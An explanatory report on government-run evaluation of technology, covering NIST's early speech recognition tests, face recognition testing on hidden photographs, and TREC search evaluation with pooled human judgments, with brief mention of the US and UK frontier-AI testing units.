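# Strengths and limits of government-run evaluation of frontier general-purpose AI

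## What government-run evaluation is and where it came from

In government-run evaluation, a public body designs, runs and scores the tests of a technology. The main such body in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST has tested speech recognisers since the 1980s, and has also tested face recognition software, search engines and machine translation. The testing method developed around bounded tasks like these, which have fixed inputs, fixed outputs and an agreed definition of error. Since 2023 the American and British governments have also had units that test frontier general-purpose models, the most capable AI models of their time. These models are not limited to bounded tasks, and people use them for an open-ended range of work, from writing software to answering medical questions.

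### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation needs a task, test data, a system to test, a metric, a referee and a published result. A speech recognition test of March 1987 had all of these in simple form. Two developers, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN, were working for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. Their programs had to transcribe spoken sentences using a vocabulary of about a thousand words. The referee was the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, by the Bureau's scientist David Pallett (1987), explains that the Bureau picked 100 recorded sentences for programs that had to work for any speaker and another 100 for programs tuned to particular voices. The developers then reported their scores to the other groups in the DARPA programme.

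The usual metric for this task is the word error rate. The scorer lines up the program's output with the correct transcript and counts wrong words (substitutions, S), missing words (deletions, D) and extra words (insertions, I). If the transcript has N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Even this simple count needs someone to set common scoring rules. In March 1987 each developer used its own scoring software, and the two sites did not write words the same way. BBN's program wrote "San Diego" as two words, while the official word list had it as one hyphenated word. In a four-word sentence ending in "San-Diego", a program that recognized every word correctly but split the name would be charged with one substitution and one insertion, an error rate of 50%. Pallett (1988) recounts in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that by October 1987 the Bureau had written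 standard scoring software for everyone to use.

The standard scoring software also misclassified errors. When a researcher named Hunt simulated a very poor recogniser that dropped 26.9% of the words, the software reported only 0.16% as dropped, because its method of aligning the recogniser's output with the correct text counted nearly all the missing words as wrong ones. For a good recogniser, the discrepancy was under 0.1 percentage points. Pallett published this flaw along with a mistake by the Bureau, which had tended to use the first 25 sentences on each speaker's tape, even though speakers read these more carefully than later ones. Outsiders can correct for such faults only if the evaluator publishes the procedure along with the scores.

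### Terms for testing AI models

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that people can compare many systems in the same way. A system learns from training data, and an evaluator examines it on test data. The two must be kept separate, because a system that has already seen the questions may only be remembering the answers. Leakage of test data into training data is called contamination.

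These tests had the problem from the start. BBN had written the 2,200 sentences from which the Bureau drew its test, and both developers had the whole collection. Pallett noted that some of the grammars in their programs had been fitted to that collection, including the test sentences, and warned that developers who kept re-running the test to compare settings were in effect training on it. For the June 1988 round, the Bureau held back part of its recordings for later use, an early step towards sequestered data, which the evaluator never shows to developers.

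A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets the public download its weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did in June 2026 with GLM-5.2, which the US government's testers later assessed. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests and receive replies. An evaluator can therefore test an open-weight model on a machine with no outside connection, but testing a closed model through its API requires sending every question to its developer.

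A model on its own only turns an input into an output. For long tasks, such as repairing a large program, engineers build a scaffold of prompts, tools and control software that feeds results back to the model and lets it try again. The same model can score very differently in two scaffolds, so a tester of general-purpose models has to decide what counts as the system before measuring anything. The Bureau faced a smaller version of this problem in 1987. A program did much better with a grammar that limited which words could follow which, so the rules required each developer to report results with and without a grammar and to change nothing else between the two runs.

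### Why research funders wanted an outside scorer

American funders adopted shared tests after a long period of little funding for speech and language research. The linguist Mark Liberman tells the story in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech recognition work from 1972. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later Pierce published a letter on speech recognition which, in Liberman's judgement, did even more damage. Pierce accused the field of attracting money with glamour and deceit. He also called its work "an experience, not an experiment", because researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and nobody learned anything definite from them.

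Jelinek's group at IBM found a way to make it an experiment by comparing rival algorithms on fixed training and test sets and scoring them automatically. Charles Wayne, who started a new speech recognition programme at DARPA in 1986 by Liberman's dating, adopted the idea and applied it to whole research groups. Some of the planning was older, as Pallett cites a DARPA programme draft on performance evaluation from December 1985. Competition between groups made a neutral evaluator more important, because groups that depend on the same funder have a stronger incentive to present their results well than a laboratory comparing its own programs.

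At first DARPA's main motive was to convince sceptics that the new programme would not repeat the old failures. In *Emerging trends* (2017), a tribute to Wayne, Kenneth Church calls the emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and argues that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. An official cannot defend a budget against people like Pierce with the researchers' own demonstrations, but a score from a body with no competing product is much harder to dismiss.

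In its mature form the arrangement goes by the name of the common task method. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, sets out how it worked:

- The organisers wrote a detailed task definition and evaluation plan in consultation with researchers, and published it before anything else.
- NIST wrote and maintained the scoring software, and released it at the start of the project.
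- Participants received training data and a development test set for practice. The organisers withheld the evaluation data until the periodic official test.
- When the results came out, every group had to explain its methods to the sponsor and to its competitors.

Many researchers disliked it and complained that it felt like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. But the scoring code was public, so they could also run it themselves, and people who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Some groups joined without funding to get the shared data and exchange methods. DARPA got evidence of gradual progress, which it could use to justify steady spending for decades, even before a successful product appeared. According to Liberman, error rates generally fell by a fixed percentage each year until they levelled off at a value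 that depended on the task and the quality of the data.

Most of the people who tell this history took part in it. Wayne (2000), in *Multilingual Topic Detection and Tracking*, credited good data and objective evaluation for three years of rapid progress in DARPA-sponsored research on finding related news stories. Liberman belongs to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which was founded in 1992 to overcome the shortage of shareable data, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022). Nobody ran the same research without shared tests for comparison, and computers became far faster over the same years, which makes it harder to say how much of the technical progress outside scoring caused. The case is strongest for the narrower claim that outside scoring allowed funding to start and continue.

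Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, agree that the field is better off with evaluation than without it, but worry that it can decay into "mindless metrics". They describe a research literature that is turning into one giant leaderboard, where a paper needs a better score but hardly needs an explanation. They also ask what the scores mean, and borrow from psychology the idea of validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. Validity is a manageable question for speech transcription, but a much larger one for a system that can do almost anything.

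The tests of the 1980s were also less independent of developers than their later reputation might suggest. In March 1987 the Bureau chose the sentences, but the developers received the recordings, ran their own programs and scored their own results. The Bureau later took over more of the process, first with common scoring software and then with withheld recordings. By 1990 NIST was scoring the developers' output itself. But *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* (2001) describes how speech developers continued to run the tests on their own machines and send in the results. Stricter control came with black-box submission, in which developers hand over compiled software and the evaluator runs it without seeing how it works. NIST's face recognition tests use this protocol.

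### NIST, CAISSI and UK AISI

Long-standing groups of specialists run NIST's older tests. An archived list from NIST's Speech Group shows speaker and language recognition tests from 1996 onward and machine translation tests from 2001 onward. Other groups run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations that began in 1992, and the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023.

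A newer unit at NIST, which has had three names, handles frontier models. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). President Trump then issued an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" across the federal government, and as a result the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, by autumn 2026. Dinner (2026) describes the order's effects at NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The new term describes no new technical threshold, and some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand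 to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

CAISSI formally reports directly to the director of NIST, but by November 2026 its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Under its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and it compares American models with those of foreign rivals. Developers take part voluntarily, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which describes leading companies as partners in pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its public release.

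The British government's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests frontier models. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The two units ran a joint pre-deployment evaluation before either dropped "Safety" from its name.

### Tests that governments run, fund, require or cite

Governments fund, require or cite many tests that they do not run. A research agency may pay a university to build a benchmark and never see the answer key. A law may require a company to have its model tested by an auditor that the company chooses and pays. A ministry may quote a score from a private leaderboard in a policy paper. In each case, someone else keeps the test data and decides what counts as an error. The DARPA programme split the roles between two government agencies. One funded the research, and the other, which had no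 stake in its success, evaluated the results. These differences matter for frontier models because a phrase such as "government-backed testing" can cover any of these arrangements, which give very different grounds for trusting a result.

Some of the older method should carry over easily to general-purpose models. A referee can still publish an evaluation plan in advance and report the faults in its own procedure. Other parts relied on conditions that were easy to meet when tasks were bounded. Developers were willing to hand over their software, or at least to run it on recordings they had not seen. Everyone could agree on what an error was, and the technology changed slowly enough that a test that took months to prepare was still useful when its results came out. A small staff could do the work, and the referee had little to gain or lose from the outcome. Each of these conditions is in doubt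 for a closed general-purpose model. It is unclear which parts of the method still work without them, and what a public evaluator can use in place of the rest.

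## How NIST tests face recognition software on hidden photographs

Face recognition developers have very little control over how NIST tests their software. NIST keeps the test photographs private, runs the software on its own machines and publishes the results under each developer's name. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) runs continuously rather than in annual rounds. NIST formed it in 2023 by splitting the Face Recognition Vendor Test in two. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), FRTE took the tests that concern identity, and another programme took those that analyse images in other ways, such as estimating a person's age.

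### Matching, searching and two kinds of error

Face recognition software turns a photograph into a template, a block of data that represents the face. It then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. In one-to-one matching (verification), the software compares two photographs, such as one taken of a traveller and the one in their passport, to decide whether they show the same person. In one-to-many matching (identification), it compares one photograph with a gallery, perhaps of millions of people, and returns the closest candidates.

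Whoever owns the system chooses a threshold and treats any score at or above it as a match. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that fall short of it. A higher threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 pairs of photographs that show one person and a million pairs that show two different people:

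| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | FNMR | Different-person pairs accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.2% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 3.0 | 4 | 0.4% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 3.5 | 9 | 0.9% | 1 | 0.0001% |

All three rows describe the same software. A vendor could quote the 0.2% from the first row and look more than four times as accurate as a rival that quoted the 0.9% from the last row. NIST therefore compares products by their false non-match rate at a fixed false match rate, which is one in 100,000 or one in a million in its current one-to-one tables.

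Raw scores cannot be used to compare products. In *Face Recognition*, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) gives the scores of four algorithms for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave 6,803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because on either scale fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave 2,521, which is weak evidence of a match because nearly half of all pairs of different people would score at least that high. Nobody can interpret such a score without first running a very large number of comparisons between different people.

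Searching a gallery of photographs is harder than comparing two photographs. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search through 12 million people would return about 12 wrong people on average. NIST measures searches in two ways because buyers handle this problem differently. Detectives with one photograph from a crime scene can look through the top 50 candidates, so NIST reports how often the right person appears on the list, and at what rank. A licensing office that checks tens of thousands of applicants a day for duplicate identities cannot do that. It needs software that returns only candidates who score above a strict threshold, and NIST reports how often the software then fails to return the right person.

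### From signed agreement to published score

Any organisation in the world can enter the test free of charge, but it must first sign a participation agreement. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), participants cannot stay anonymous, and they agree in advance that their results will be public even if they do badly.

The developer then makes its software work with an interface that NIST publishes, a short list of functions in the programming language C++. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) describes one version, in which one function loads the settings, another turns images into a template, and a third compares two templates and returns a score. NIST stores the templates, but the developer chooses their format. If the software finds no face in a photograph,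 it must still return a template, even an empty one, and the comparison function must accept it, so difficult photographs stay in the test.

Under the black-box protocol, developers send only compiled code. *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) sets rules that make this safe for the evaluator. The software may not read from or write to any outside file, server or connection, which stops it from sending the photographs to its developer. It must give the same output for the same input whatever it has processed before, so it cannot adapt to the test set. It may not include licence checks or usage limits, and it must keep working for at least six months. If NIST detects outside communication or memory between calls, it can stop testing everything from that supplier and describe the breach in its public reports.

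Before submitting, the developer runs its software on a small set of images in NIST's validation package. NIST then runs the software on the same images and must get identical outputs, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Prize Challenge 2017* (2017). This check makes a faulty installation an unlikely explanation for a poor score.

The developer encrypts the package with NIST's public key and signs it with its own private key. NIST explains in its instructions that encryption keeps the code private and the signature proves who sent it. For the 2024 test of faces in video, developers used a web form to send NIST a download link for the encrypted file, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024).

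NIST then runs the code, dividing the work among many processor cores. Version 6.0 of the one-to-one interface sets these limits:

- The median time to turn an image of 640 by 480 pixels into a template must stay under 1.5 seconds on a single core.
- The median time to compare two templates must stay under 0.1 milliseconds. NIST allowed 5 milliseconds until March 2021.
- A developer can send one submission every four calendar months to each of the main tracks. In 2017 the interval was three months.

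NIST runs the software on ordinary hardware. In 2017 it had Intel server processors and a few machines with graphics processors, and it warned developers that results would take much longer for software that needed graphics processors. NIST's iris recognition test uses the same submission form, and its page, updated in October (NIST, 2026), lists 2.3 GHz Intel Xeon processors for recent entries. For the test's reopening on 30 November 2026, NIST specified a 3.1 GHz model and a limit of two seconds per image.

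To enter one-to-many testing, developers must first show high accuracy in one-to-one matching, a requirement NIST (2019) already had in place by September 2019. In October 2026 NIST set a new minimum one-to-one accuracy for new participants, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. Burt (2026), in *Biometric testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow*, groups the change with stricter requirements from the Department of Homeland Security and European regulators. The threshold probably also saves NIST from running searches through millions of faces, which take a lot of computing time, on software that has little chance of doing well.

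NIST uses scripts to produce the results. Its 2017 plan called for a leaderboard and a report card for each algorithm, with older results kept in a public archive. At the time, developers got their one-to-one test results in about ten days. That speed depends on scoring without human judgment, which is possible because NIST already knows who is in each photograph.

The tests need continuing maintenance. NIST closed its face and iris tests in August 2025 and planned to reopen them on 8 September with new computing infrastructure and datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. After the change, NIST noticed that numerical software ran more slowly on identical hardware under the newer operating system. It marked the iris test's recent timings as provisional while it looked for the reason, much as Pallett published corrections in the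 1980s.

### The photographs

The test sets come from the routine business of the state. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary by a company that takes part, describes four of them:

- Visa photographs show more than 100,000 applicants from over 100 countries. They are generally of high quality, although some are copies of paper prints.
- Mugshots show more than a million adults in the United States, photographed by police under controlled conditions.
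- Border photographs show more than a million travellers. Officers take them quickly with webcams, often against strong light, and some faces are partly out of frame.
- Kiosk photographs come from automatic cameras with no operator. Many people are looking down, and some pictures have other faces in the background.

A private evaluator would struggle to build a photo collection like this. People who apply for a visa, cross a border or get arrested must let the government photograph them, and many return years later for another picture. Each picture goes into an official file that links it to a person. NIST does not collect most of these photographs itself, and in a 2021 report it thanked two offices of the Department of Homeland Security for image data.

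A large company could gather as many faces from the web, but developers may have trained on the same pictures, and no official has checked whose face is in each one. Rivals would also have little reason to trust the company's collection. Secrecy protects the people in the photographs as well as the test, so NIST could hardly publish millions of mugshots even if it wanted developers to have them. The claim that only a government could hold such data is therefore a little too strong if it is about size, but hard to dispute for photographs of this kind with identities attached.

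### Results since 2013

The most striking result is in a report by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*. NIST ran 127 algorithms, mainly on 26.6 million mugshots of 12.3 million people. It also repeated exactly an earlier test, whose results it had published in April 2014, by searching for mugshots in a gallery of 1.6 million people. The best algorithms compared as follows:

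| What counts as a miss | Submitted October 2013 | Submitted June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The right person is not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| The right person is not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| The right person scores below a threshold that lets 1 in 1,000 searches for absent people return a false candidate | 9.7% | 1.6% |

At least 28 developers had produced algorithms that outperformed the best one from 2013. Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to deep convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning that had replaced the older methods. Between 2010 and 2013, before that change, the leading developer cut its misses by only about 30%.

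Because NIST had kept the old test, it could measure the improvement under the same conditions. It is less clear whether NIST's testing also helped cause the improvement. The report credits NIST's regular evaluations with fostering progress, but much of the new technique came from research on public collections of photographs, and most universities active in the field did not take part in the test.

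Measured accuracy depends heavily on the metric. In a gallery of 12 million people, with one recent photograph of each, Microsoft's best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. With a threshold that limited false alarms to one in 1,000 searches, the same algorithm missed the right person 15.8% of the time, and a competitor's missed 10.7%. A police force with staff to review the results could reasonably have bought a different product from an office without reviewers. The lowest miss rates were also approaching the rate of clerical errors in the photographs' labels, so NIST printed a corrected figure of 0.27% next to the 0.45%.

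NIST's next big study, released in December 2019, examined whether accuracy differs between demographic groups. It covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers and used more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. Most of the algorithms varied widely in accuracy from group to group. These differences matter because a system normally applies one threshold to everybody.

Grother's 2026 talk gives an example, using an algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics and men aged 20 to 35. At a single fixed threshold, the algorithm confused two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons. It confused two different men born in Ghana about once in 1,550, some fifteen times as often. Measuring this gap requires photographs with reliable records of age, sex and country of birth. The gaps persisted in the one-to-one results of September 2026, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1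 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

Neurotechnology compiled the following figures for current overall accuracy from NIST's one-to-one table on 19 October 2026. The company has an interest in how it ranks, but anyone can check the figures against NIST's table.

| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
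| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, with the head turned by 45 degrees or more between them | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The median developer's error rate is about twice the best developer's on mugshots and nearly seventeen times the best developer's on border photographs, so the table is much more useful to a buyer for an airport than to a buyer for a police booking desk. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between vendors are narrowing in one-to-many searches.

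In March 2026 the one-to-one test included more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Newcomers can do well. In September a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose to the top ranks of the one-to-many test, according to Singal (2026) in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*. But leading software can also stay ahead for a long time. An algorithm that QazSmartVision submitted at the end of 2024 still had the lowest miss rate in several one-to-many categories in mid-February 2026, according to Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*. Buyers may therefore still find some of the best products in a year-old NIST report.

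### Why vendors take part

A developer that enters spends some engineering time and risks public embarrassment, but customers look at the results. NIST designed the tests to help US government agencies and law enforcement decide where and how to use face recognition, and these are among the industry's largest customers. Results can influence buyers for years. When NIST published new one-to-many fingerprint results, Neurotechnology's head of biometrics research told Biometric Update that many tenders had relied on the previous evaluation, from 2012.

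Vendors also advertise their ranks. ROC (2025) promoted itself as the top American vendor in FRTE, which it called the national benchmark for face recognition. Paravision claimed the best overall result of any vendor from the Americas and Europe that July. Quite a few companies can claim first place, because the test covers several categories of photographs and vendors can limit the comparison to their own region. NIST endorses none of them, and Grother states in the talk that its benchmarks are not certification or procurement.

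Black-box submission removes a company's main reason to stay away, because NIST can measure its best algorithm without the company revealing the design to NIST or to competitors. The company also sees how the algorithm performs on data it could not obtain elsewhere. However, outsiders learn less about the methods. DARPA's speech researchers had to explain their methods to each other after every test, whereas NIST's 2018 report does not describe how any of the 127 algorithms work. The ranking is good enough for a buyer, but it gives little help to a researcher who wants to know why one algorithm beats another.

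### Where the scores stop applying

A very low error rate on mugshots applies only to mugshots searched against other mugshots. The mugshot set contains only American adults, and the visa and border sets over-represent some countries because of who applies and who travels. Grother describes a "capture envelope" of pose, lighting, resolution and similar conditions within which face recognition works. Software can fail in unexpected ways outside it. For instance, images shrunk to 32 by 24 pixels can produce high similarity scores between two different people. Very poor images, long-term ageing, injuries and children's faces cause most of the remaining problems in one-to-one matching. Twins are a separate problem, and about 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin.

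NIST has added harder conditions to its tests. Its 2018 study included 90,000 faces from surveillance-style video, and the 2024 video test added footage shot from more than 300 metres away. But a city that wants to search its own street cameras still has to test the software on pictures from those cameras.

The software may differ too. The algorithms NIST tested in 2018 were prototypes from company laboratories, and a customer's installed system may contain older software. Grother and colleagues advised buyers to check for this and ask their suppliers for the latest version. A working system also has a camera, an operator, a chosen threshold and often a human reviewer, who makes mistakes as well. NIST left live systems such as automated border gates out of the 2018 test, so its scores cover only the algorithm.

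Developers can also tune their software to the test. They never see the photographs, but they know what kinds there are, which false match rate NIST uses for its tables and how their last version scored. They can collect similar pictures, train on them and submit a new version four months later. NIST wants some of this, because software that improves on border photographs is useful at borders. But the software may improve on NIST's particular sets faster than it improves in real use, and a rising score on the same photographs could reflect either kind of improvement. The four-month interval slows this tuning, and NIST can replace the photographs, as it planned to do during the 2025 shutdown.

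## How NIST tests text search with pooled human judgments

NIST knows who is in its face photographs before a test begins, but nobody can say in advance which of several hundred thousand documents would help a person with a particular question, and reading them all would take far too long. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) therefore has the competing search systems find candidate documents, and NIST then pays people to judge them. This means NIST has an answer key only after the participants have submitted their results.

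### From Cranfield to TREC

The underlying method comes from experiments that Cyril Cleverdon began at Cranfield, England, in the 1950s. A Cranfield-style test collection has fixed sets of documents and questions, and a list of which documents are relevant to each question. Anyone with the collection can score a search system without recruiting users.

This convenience depends on some doubtful assumptions, which NIST's Ellen Voorhees listed in her talk *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. The method treats a document as useful if it is on the right topic, regardless of what the searcher has already read. It also lets one person's judgments stand for those of all users, and assumes that the judge has found every relevant document. Voorhees defends the method on the grounds that the collections exist to compare systems, so an error matters only if it changes which system scores higher.

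Before TREC, the collections were also too small to convince industry. The largest in common use had about 12,000 documents. In the late 1980s, the search company DIALOG declined to adopt statistical methods from university laboratories because nobody had tested them on large collections, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). Charles Wayne of DARPA then asked Donna Harman of NIST to build a larger collection for a DARPA research programme. She finished it in 1991, with about 750,000 documents, and proposed opening it to everyone and holding a workshop to compare results. About 25 organisations took part in the first TREC in 1992.

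### A year of TREC

TREC consists of tracks, each devoted to one search problem, such as finding legal documents or answering questions about videos. NIST's *TREC Lingo* describes the usual calendar:

- Teams register by March, and in spring they receive the documents and some practice questions.
- Two or three weeks before the deadline, the organisers release the test questions, called topics.
- Each team runs its own system on its own machines and sends in a "run", for example the top 1,000 documents for each topic in ranked order.
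- Assessors judge a selection of the documents, and the organisers send each team its scores.
- Teams write up their methods in October and discuss them at the conference in November.

A traditional topic has a short title, a sentence describing what the searcher wants and a paragraph on what would count as relevant. The assessors are contractors, many of them former intelligence analysts. Under the rule NIST's *Data* (2000) gives them, a document is relevant if someone writing a report on the topic would use any information in it, however small the passage.

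Participants have far more freedom than vendors in the face recognition tests. They hold the documents and the topics, and NIST never handles their software. A team could cheat by reading the documents itself and moving the most relevant ones to the top of its results. But it could not copy the answers, and it would gain little by cheating because NIST does not recognise a winner and forbids participants to use TREC results in advertising. Face recognition vendors, by contrast, enter partly to promote their rank.

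In a few tracks, the organisers kept tighter control. The Total Recall track of 2015 and 2016 tested how well systems could find nearly every relevant document, as lawyers must when a court orders a company to disclose its records. Some of the test data was sensitive, so the track offered a "sandbox" where the organisers ran participants' software. NIST notes that the sandbox, like black-box submission, protected both the data and the participants' designs. Of the five groups that took part in 2016, only two, both academic, used it. The 2013 Microblog track kept its collection of tweets on a central server, and participants searched it through an API.

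### Pooling and scoring

Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a large shared test collection in 1975, but never got the money to build it. To reduce the number of documents that had to be judged, Spärck Jones suggested pooling, which TREC later adopted. The evaluator takes the top documents from every run, traditionally the first 100, removes duplicates and gives the rest to an assessor, who sees them in order of document number. This hides how highly any system ranked them. The scoring software treats every document outside the pool as not relevant.

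Suppose systems A and B enter a test with a pool depth of three. A year later, system C is tested on the finished collection.

| Rank | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1, relevant | D2, not relevant | D7, never judged |
| 2 | D2, not relevant | D6, relevant | D1, relevant |
| 3 | D3, relevant | D1, relevant | D6, relevant |
| 4 | D4, never judged | D4, never judged | D2, not relevant |
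| 5 | D5, never judged | D3, relevant | D3, relevant |

The pool contains D1, D2, D3 and D6, and the assessor finds three of them relevant. A common score is average precision. At the rank of each relevant document, the scorer calculates what share of the documents so far are relevant, then adds up these shares and divides by the number of relevant documents in the answer key:

- System A: (1/1 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.56
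- System B: (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.59
- System C: (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.59

System A loses points for missing D6 altogether. The mean over all topics, often about 50, gives the system's overall score.

Some newer tracks grade relevance from 0 to 3 and use a measure called nDCG@10. It adds up the grades of the first ten documents, dividing the grade at rank *i* by log₂(*i* + 1), so a document in third place counts half as much as one in first. It then divides the total by the highest total any ordering could achieve, so a perfect score is 1.

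### Relevant documents outside the pool

System C's first result, D7, was not in the pool, so it counted as a mistake. If an assessor had read D7 and found it relevant, C's score would have been 0.95 and B's would have fallen to 0.44. The answer key therefore favours systems similar to those that helped to create it, and new systems that find documents older ones missed are most at risk of scoring too low.

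Voorhees's talk cites a 1998 study by Justin Zobel that looked for this bias in TREC's early collections. Zobel found that the assessors had missed relevant documents, but that these were spread fairly evenly across systems, so outsiders were not particularly disadvantaged. NIST also runs its own check, called "leave out uniques". For each team, NIST removes from the answer key every relevant document that only that team found, rescores all the runs, and looks at how far the team falls.

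The danger grows with the size of the collection. In a very large one, the top 100 results can be almost entirely documents that repeat the topic's words, so assessors never see relevant documents that use different wording. NIST discourages researchers from using its 2021 Deep Learning collection for this reason.

Attempts to reduce judging can also introduce bias. In 2017 NIST tried an algorithm that chose the next document to judge from whichever run had been yielding the most relevant ones. For one topic with 324 known relevant documents, a single run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100. Voorhees's *Building Reusable Test Collections* reports that in a later simulation that allowed few judgments, this run supplied a third of the relevant documents in the answer key. Voorhees concludes that an evaluator should look for an unbiased set of relevant documents, even if it is smaller,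 but admits that nobody knows how to guarantee one.

TREC-COVID, a test collection built for the pandemic, shows how much shallow pools can affect a single system's rank. It ran five rounds between April and August 2020 on a growing set of research articles. When NIST rescored the first round's 143 submissions with judgments from the second round added, the overall order hardly changed. But one submission moved 33 places when ranked by the share of its top five documents that were relevant. In later rounds, NIST removed documents it had already judged for a topic before scoring, so that nobody could earn points by returning known answers.

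### When assessors disagree

Reasonable people disagree about whether a document is relevant much more than about who is in a photograph. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested whether this disagreement undermines the results by obtaining three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics from TREC-4, held in 1995. The assessors' agreement was only around 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical judgments. Yet the systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever judgments were used, which Voorhees took as a reason to keep relying on the collections.

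Statisticians measure such similarity with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In Voorhees's experiments tau was about 0.89, so changing the assessor reversed only five or six pairs of systems in every hundred. The rankings changed little because a strict assessor lowers every system's score, and one assessor's unusual judgments on a topic have little effect on an average over dozens of topics.

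The absolute scores are much less stable. They change with the assessor, the topics and the documents, so Voorhees considers it invalid to compare scores from different years' collections. A face recognition buyer can use a false match rate to estimate how often the software will go wrong on similar photographs, but a TREC score of 0.59 is useful only for comparison with another system's score on the same collection.

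Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on TREC's 2019 Deep Learning collection, which is still popular with developers of search models. Its questions come from real users of the search engine Bing and have no description or narrative. Eight academics rejudged passages for 43 topics, two to each topic. Agreement on the four-grade scale was only 0.15. For the question "is cdg airport in main paris", both judges wanted to know the distance or travel time, but one accepted passages that merely placed the airport near Paris and the other rejected most of them. The system rankings still correlated at 0.88 to 0.90.

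Parry and colleagues also scored the new human judgments as if they were the output of a search system. They scored about 0.81 on nDCG@10 against the original answer key, while the best systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would probably be fitting the preferences of the 2019 assessors. Some systems that used large language models, or had learned from their output, ranked considerably lower under the new judgments. A test collection can therefore become less useful once its answers are public, even if every answer was reasonable.

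### What TREC was worth

NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate TREC's economic value from 1991 to 2009. Rowe and colleagues received 404 survey responses and used the 93 from people at American organisations. They asked each person whether TREC's contribution to their organisation's research was worth at least a given sum. They raised the sum after a yes or lowered it after a no until the answer changed. The first sum depended mainly on half the cost of the organisation's search researchers over the years they had used TREC.

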